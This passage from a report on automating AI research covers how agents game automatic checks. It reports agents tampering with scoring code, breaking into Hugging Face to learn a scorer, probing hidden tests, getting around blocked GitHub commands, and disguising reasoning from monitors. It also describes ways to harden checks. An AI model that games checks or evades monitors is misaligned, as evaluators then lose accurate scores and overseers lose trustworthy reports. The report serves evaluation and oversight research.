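Training on a check can spread an exploit in a similar way. If an exploit starts out in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and each round of training doubles its odds, it will appear in about half of all attempts after ten rounds. Random errors are less dangerous because the wrong answers they reward have little in common, so the model has no single habit to learn. That may be why, in the experiments described earlier, wrongly rewarding a single keyword harmed a Qwen model far more than randomly reversing 40% of verdicts. However, a Llama model collapsed under random errors too.

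A model can exploit a check without reasoning about it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a model that learned to find pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognizing which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

A capable model can also look for a flaw deliberately, and may then need only a few attempts where a blind search would need thousands. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), quoted by Rogero, found that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of gaming episodes. Often the model treated the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

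### How often models game research tasks

In 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 model and found gaming in roughly 1% of all attempts, according to OpenAI's summary in the model's system card. The rate was much higher on RE-Bench's kernel task, where o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. With so few runs, the true rate on that task could be from about 9% to 40%.

On another RE-Bench task, METR reported gaming in almost 100% of runs, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication attempt. The agent has to speed up a training script while keeping the resulting parameters almost the same. The checker only measures the time and compares the parameters with a baseline, so a script could pass without training anything.

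An agent's access to the scorer also matters. An agent that can read the scoring code can study it for flaws, while one that sees only a score has to find them by trial and error. An agent that can edit the code may not need to find a flaw. In the kernel runs, for example, o3 changed how the environment recorded time.

Gaming rates also vary widely with the kind of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models without asking them to cheat and found gaming in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks but only 2.9% on narrow tasks such as writing kernels. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, reports a rate of 82.5% on a task where the same entities appeared in both training and test data, and 16.3% on a classification task with no real pattern to learn. Some of the 82.5%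 may reflect carelessness, because human researchers also overlook such overlaps, but the results are equally misleading in either case.

How a company trains its models also affects how often they game checks. Across the 13 models that Thaman tested, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning was associated with higher rates. Using automatic checks as a source of training rewards may therefore produce models that are more likely to game later checks, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is evidence that it doesn't have to.

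It is less clear whether stronger models game checks more. Two of the three studies Rogero compares found that they generally do, with exceptions for OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. The third found the opposite. The gaming methods do seem to be getting more sophisticated. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

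### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite, so hiding the tests was not enough to prevent cheating.

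The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its runs are the same. The gap comes from how the evaluator counts gamed runs. For a simpler example, suppose a model attempts ten hard tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and games five. Its success rate is 30% if the gamed runs count as failures, 60% if the evaluator discards them and 80% if they count as successes.

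A gamed run doesn't show what the model would have done without the exploit. If it would always have failed, 30% is right, and if it would always have succeeded, 80% is. Discarding the gamed runs gives 60%, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the gamed tasks are probably harder for the model than the rest, and 60% is too high. Even 30% is too high if the evaluator missed some of the gaming and counted it as honest success.

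METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

A score can be misleading even when few runs are gamed. If a model passes 60% of its tasks and 1% of all its runs are gamed passes, its success rate without the exploits would be between 59% and 60%, so the reported score is accurate enough for most purposes. But the error can be much larger if the gamed runs fall on the few tasks that determine the result. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. An automatic score is much easier to trust if the evaluator also reports how many runs were gamed, on which tasks, and how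 the score changes depending on how those runs are counted.

A team that only wants a faster kernel has an easier decision. It should count a gamed kernel as a failure, because the kernel is useless to the team regardless of what the model could have written without gaming the check. The hard part is identifying which kernels are gamed.

### What it costs to harden a check

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to game the check. Half of the runs in *BAITBENCH* included an instruction to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalize. The instruction lowered the rate of gaming by about 6 percentage points, from over 50%, but one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gamed more often with the instruction than without it.

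*Hidden tests* catch a program that works only on the tests the agent can see. Someone has to write them and keep them out of the agent's reach, and they become less reliable with repeated use. If each gamed program has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests, a team that keeps submitting new ones has a 64% chance of getting one through within 20 tries. Hidden tests also miss any flaw they share with the visible tests. If both sets measure loss with the same leaky attention code, the leak will go undetected in both. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems and found that a language model judge was very good at detecting unambiguous gaming and that hidden tests added little to it.

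A community review of Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of computer tasks, led to revisions of 28 of its 89 tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) starts from the revised version and adds shortcuts that leave a record whenever an agent uses one. Every recorded use is genuine, but agents may also find shortcuts that nobody planted, so the count is a lower bound on how often they use shortcuts.

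Blocking one method may also lead an agent to try another. Rogero cites a report in which the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

*A second check* helps most if it fails in different ways from the first. If each check misses 10% of gamed results and their errors are unrelated, 1% of gamed results get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. The second check takes extra computing and also rejects some honest work. Shetty and Jain (2025) maintain GSO, a benchmark of realistic code-optimization problems. They added a separate detector after finding that leading models exploited the evaluation software and overfitted to the tests.

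The second check has to stay out of the training loop, or the model will optimize against both checks. Rogero describes this problem with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors can help detect gaming, but when developers reward models based on the monitor's verdict, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep gaming. A company therefore has to give up some of a check's value for training to keep it useful as a test.

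*Reading transcripts*, the logs of everything an agent wrote and did, can reveal gaming that the final result doesn't show. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses transcripts as well as scoring tasks, as explained in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. According to Rogero, Cursor, which makes coding software, had a language model review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful repairs as cases where Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

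People can't read transcripts as fast as agents produce them. Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days, and a person who spent ten minutes reading each one would need about 117 hours. A language model can do the reading, but its mistakes also create work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are gamed, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 gamed runs and about 20 honest ones, and someone has to check which are which.

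*Human spot checks* save time because a reviewer inspects only a sample of the results. A random sample is good for estimating how common gaming is but poor for finding rare cases. If 2% of results are gamed, a reviewer has to inspect 149 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A team that will use only the best results should inspect those first, because a search pushes exploits to the top. Reading the ten fastest of 1,000 kernels at half an hour each takes five hours. Spot checks work only if the reviewer can recognize the fault, and many errors in research code are hard to see.

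### Does a hardened check still count as automatic?

Hidden tests, a second program, and a language model that reads transcripts all meet the definition of an automatic check given at the start, since no person judges each result. Spot checks are a mixed case. Of the 1,000 kernels, 990 get only an automatic verdict, but the team trusts the ten it uses partly because a person checked them.

For kernels, the human work often doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of results. When a reviewer finds a kernel that passes only because the test inputs are all positive, the team can add negative inputs and rerun the check on every stored kernel. An hour of reading may then correct hundreds of verdicts. If models keep finding new exploits, people will have to keep reading, but they can still read far fewer kernels than the models write.

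The leaky attention code could work the same way. Once someone has noticed the leak, a program can test all later candidates for it by swapping a token at every position. But if each candidate is wrong in a new way, as with experiments whose data and measure of success the agent chose itself, finding one fault is little help in checking the next candidate. Someone has to read each one before the team can rely on it, and the scoring program saves the team only some arithmetic.

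## Can a step be moved from human judgment to automatic checking?

Making an automatic check more robust helps only at steps that already have one. For steps that people judge, researchers have tried to create a check by reducing the question to a number, listing what a good answer must contain, or implementing ideas and scoring the results. Others train models on tasks that a program can score, hoping that the models' judgment will also improve at steps without an automatic check.

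### Turning the question into a number

Whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves is a question with no obvious score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave it one by letting a weak language model stand in for the people. The weak model labels training data for a stronger model and gets some labels wrong. A training method is good if the strong model ends up better than its teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

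PGR = (new method − weak model) / (correct answers − weak model)

Here "new method" and "correct answers" stand for the strong model's accuracy after each kind of training. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Anthropic published the study in April 2026. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a model to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. They chose their own methods, ran the experiments and shared what they found. They closed 97% of the gap (a PGR of 0.97) in 800 hours of combined work. Two of the researchers closed 23% after spending seven days tuning four published methods. At eight hours a day each, that is 112 hours of work, about a seventh of the agents' time.

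The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test data more like tuning data. Results on new kinds of data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

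A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training software, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that this method had scored only 0.78. It uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the weak model's labels are wrong, and those preferences were too weak on the production data to help. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

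The formula is also limited because calculating a PGR requires the correct answers. The researchers had them because people can already do these tasks, but nobody could supply them for a system that was better than every person at the task. The study made the problem checkable by replacing it with a similar one whose answers are known, and people still have to judge how similar the two are.

### Ten failures, ten sets of benchmarks

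*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

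Each method received a score on three to five benchmarks, equal to the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The total was the geometric mean of those shares, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark to get a total above zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

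For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Anyone replacing a judgment with a number should therefore probably use several numbers that measure the same thing in different ways.

The study also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't see a result and revise their idea. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best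 of 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it is, while the best of four would look about 2 points better.

The two studies got different results on whether agents do better when people suggest where to start. In the weak-to-strong study, agents that were each given a different vague starting direction did much better than agents given none, which soon settled on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human-written idea and found no benefit over 30 runs without one. Starting five agents from different human ideas didn't help either. This may be because the literature on these ten failures already pointed to methods that worked. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach.

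In an early test on a much larger model, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comparison favors the agent, because it was optimizing its score on that audit, while Anthropic's training had many other aims.

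### Writing a rubric

It is harder to find a single number for an experimental plan, but an expert can often list what a good plan must include. For PaperBench, the papers' authors helped to write such lists. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models write them instead, and then used them for training:

1. A model reads a published paper and describes the problem its authors faced, along with 15 requirements for a good plan.
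2. A second model keeps the ten best requirements.
3. The model in training sees only the problem and writes a plan.
4. A frozen copy of that model sees the requirements too and grades the plan. It counts a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general rules, such as being specific and cost-efficient.
5. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words.

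A plan that meets seven of the ten requirements earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. The grader is no more capable than the writer was at the start, but grading is easier than writing the plan because the requirements come from research that has already been finished.

To test the trained model, 25 machine learning experts compared its plans with those of the original model for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and mostly found them sounder, but preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time. The experts considered 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan.

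Automatic graders matched the experts only loosely. When three leading models voted on the plans, their agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.297 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is equivalent to agreeing about 65% of the time if chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The experts didn't agree closely with each other either. All three experts assigned to a goal preferred the same model's plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, you would expect all three to agree on about 37 goals, though tied scores may have lowered the observed count.

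A grader this noisy can still be useful in training if its errors are mostly random. But after about 120 training steps, the frozen copy of the model that served as grader kept giving higher scores, while a stronger grader's scores stopped rising with them. The plans had begun to fill with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100, which they could identify only because they had the stronger grader for comparison. A company training the most capable model in existence wouldn't have a stronger grader and would need human experts instead.

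A rubric drawn from one paper can also penalize a better idea. For example, one of the study's research goals is to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. The rubric for that goal requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, which is the method the paper used. A plan that solved the problem another way would lose the point.

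*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) avoids grading free text by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. A program can then compare the model's choice with an answer key, but the quality of the key still depends on the judgment used to produce it.

### Running the idea

Nobody carried out the plans in the rubric study. The finding that highly rated AI ideas did poorly in practice is a reason to test plans by carrying them out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes an idea in plain English, has a language model write the code, runs the experiment and returns the score. They used it on two tasks. The first was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems more accurately, and the second was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, with the training time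 fixed at 25 minutes and the loss as the score.

The system first ran a search in which a model proposed new ideas based on earlier ones and their scores. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course on the same task. In the speedrun, the best recipe cut the time to the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record at the time was 2.1 minutes. Careful tuning also contributed a lot to the mathematics result, and a program could already score tuning without any new system.

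Si and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train a model to generate better ideas. The average idea improved, with average accuracy on the mathematics task rising from 25% to 34%, counting failed experiments as zero. But the best idea in each round did not improve, and the ideas became much less varied. In the speedrun, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end.

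The reward explains much of this. An idea whose code failed scored zero, and an idea that ran scored 1 divided by its loss. A safe change that leaves the loss at the baseline of 3.255 scores 0.307, while the best recipe from the search, with a loss of 3.141, scores 0.318. An ambitious idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to score higher on average than the safe change. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model also learned to reason less.

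A research team doesn't need a high average, because it can discard 127 failed ideas if the 128th is a breakthrough. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer answers and penalising similar ideas, among other remedies, but saw no clear gain in the early rounds and stopped. For now, their results favour using execution scores to select ideas rather than to train the model that proposes them.

Testing ideas by running them is also practical only when each run is short. A 25-minute run on eight chips costs about $7 at $2 per chip-hour, so the 68 rounds of speedrun training cost up to about $58,000. The same number of full-size runs like the one described earlier would cost about $78 billion. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning ideas also work in larger models.

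### Relying on generalization

If training on checkable tasks improved a model's judgment in general, nobody would need a separate check for each step. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on everyday conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. A language model then compared each copy's answers with a reference model's.

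| Training | Score on competition mathematics | Share of conversations won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many fields, scored against known answers | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Conversation, scored by a learned reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics clearly helped with conversation. Some of that gain may be shallow, because the untrained model could only continue text and had to learn to answer at all. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers won 30.3%, so more checkable data didn't seem to help further. The gap to 61.2% may be partly an artefact, because the language model that judged the conversations may share the reward model's preferences. Still, the result suggests that checkable tasks teach only part of what makes a good answer to an open question.

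There is less evidence on research judgment, but it supports the same conclusion. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* tested models on judging management research. Leading general models averaged 31.1%, although their developers have presumably trained them on many checkable tasks. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering scored 40.3%, and models trained on examples of past decisions scored 55.0% to 59.2%. The leading models' near-chance results on TASTE fit this pattern.

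Some evidence supports the optimists. In the study by Goel and colleagues, training on rubrics from medical papers improved the model's plans for machine learning by 15%, so the model had learned something general about planning. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collects points in long tasks where an agent had to choose a direction, and labels the better choice using the outcome recorded later. Models learned to choose better, which made them more successful at the tasks. But the first result is a transfer from one field's rubrics to another's, and the second covers only choices with recorded outcomes. Neither shows that a model trained only on kernels and mathematics would choose better research questions.

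A correct final answer may come without sound reasoning. Mule and colleagues trained models to predict which idea would win, and one of them stopped writing out its reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for presenting its answer in the right format.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that when a model is trained on an easily scored task in place of one that people judge badly, it is hard to check whether the skill carries over. Suppose a company wants a model that can design experiments to reveal whether another model is honest. It trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because predictions are easy to score. To find out whether the model can also design good experiments, someone has to judge the new experiments, but people do this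 badly, which is why the company trained the model on predictions in the first place. The paper suggests measuring transfer on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen.

This problem is less serious for a team that wants cheaper training, because a bad choice eventually shows up as a disappointing model. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with judging whether a powerful system is safe to release, where discovering a mistake by experience could be catastrophic.

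### Attempts too poor to grade

A step can also look uncheckable because nobody has yet produced work good enough to grade. In the test described earlier, twelve models tried to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs argue over a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing a few pixels to a judge. GPT-3's code failed after a few steps, and GPT-4 Turbo filled in the hardest parts with placeholders. The later models GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote mostly correct code with subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two programs cooperate instead of compete. GPT-5.6 succeeded in all three of its attempts.

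The list of 14 requirements would have been nearly useless for training in 2023, because attempts at that time were so poor that the list could hardly rank them.

A list of criteria that every attempt meets can't be used to rank the attempts. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need newly selected tasks for each model as the existing ones become too easy.

Better attempts won't make every step gradable, though. The 14 requirements exist because a finished paper defines what a correct reproduction is. An experiment that nobody has run has no such paper. Excellent proposals may also be harder to rank than bad ones.

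### Where the judgment goes

A sceptic can object that these methods only move human judgment to an earlier point, when somebody decides what the program will measure.

| Study | What people decided in advance | What a program then scored |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The problem, the two models, the data and the formula | The methods from 800 hours of agents' work |
| Ten failures | The failures, the benchmarks and how much damage to other abilities to allow | About 1,600 methods |
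| Rubrics | The papers, the seven general rules and the instructions for writing requirements | Plans for thousands of research goals |
| Running ideas | Two problems, the starting code, the score and the time limit | 500 to 800 ideas per model in each search |

The decisions in the middle column are difficult. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their data resistant to gaming, but the agents still gamed it in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

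One such decision can still serve many trials. Suppose experts need 100 hours to choose and test a set of benchmarks, and two hours to judge one method by hand. The benchmarks would save time after 50 methods, and agents in the ten-failures study produced about 150 methods for each failure. Anthropic similarly argues that agents able to run enough experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent judgment would have chosen directly. This works only if the score distinguishes that choice from worse ones.

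But mistakes multiply in the same way. A person who judges 150 methods and is wrong about a random 10% of them makes 15 mistakes, which don't all favour the same kind of method. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, all 150 scores are wrong in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse once agents design the metrics too, because a flaw in a metric spreads to all the research that optimizes it, and people may find an agent's mistakes harder to spot than a colleague's. Testing the metric would be a sensible use of some of the hours saved, for example by having experts judge a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring methods without seeing the scores.

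The reply is strongest where many trials share one goal. The team that used the shorter attention window could score hundreds of recipes against the same target loss, but it decided only once to work on reducing training compute. To score that decision, someone would first have to decide how much saved compute is worth a given reduction in, say, false statements.
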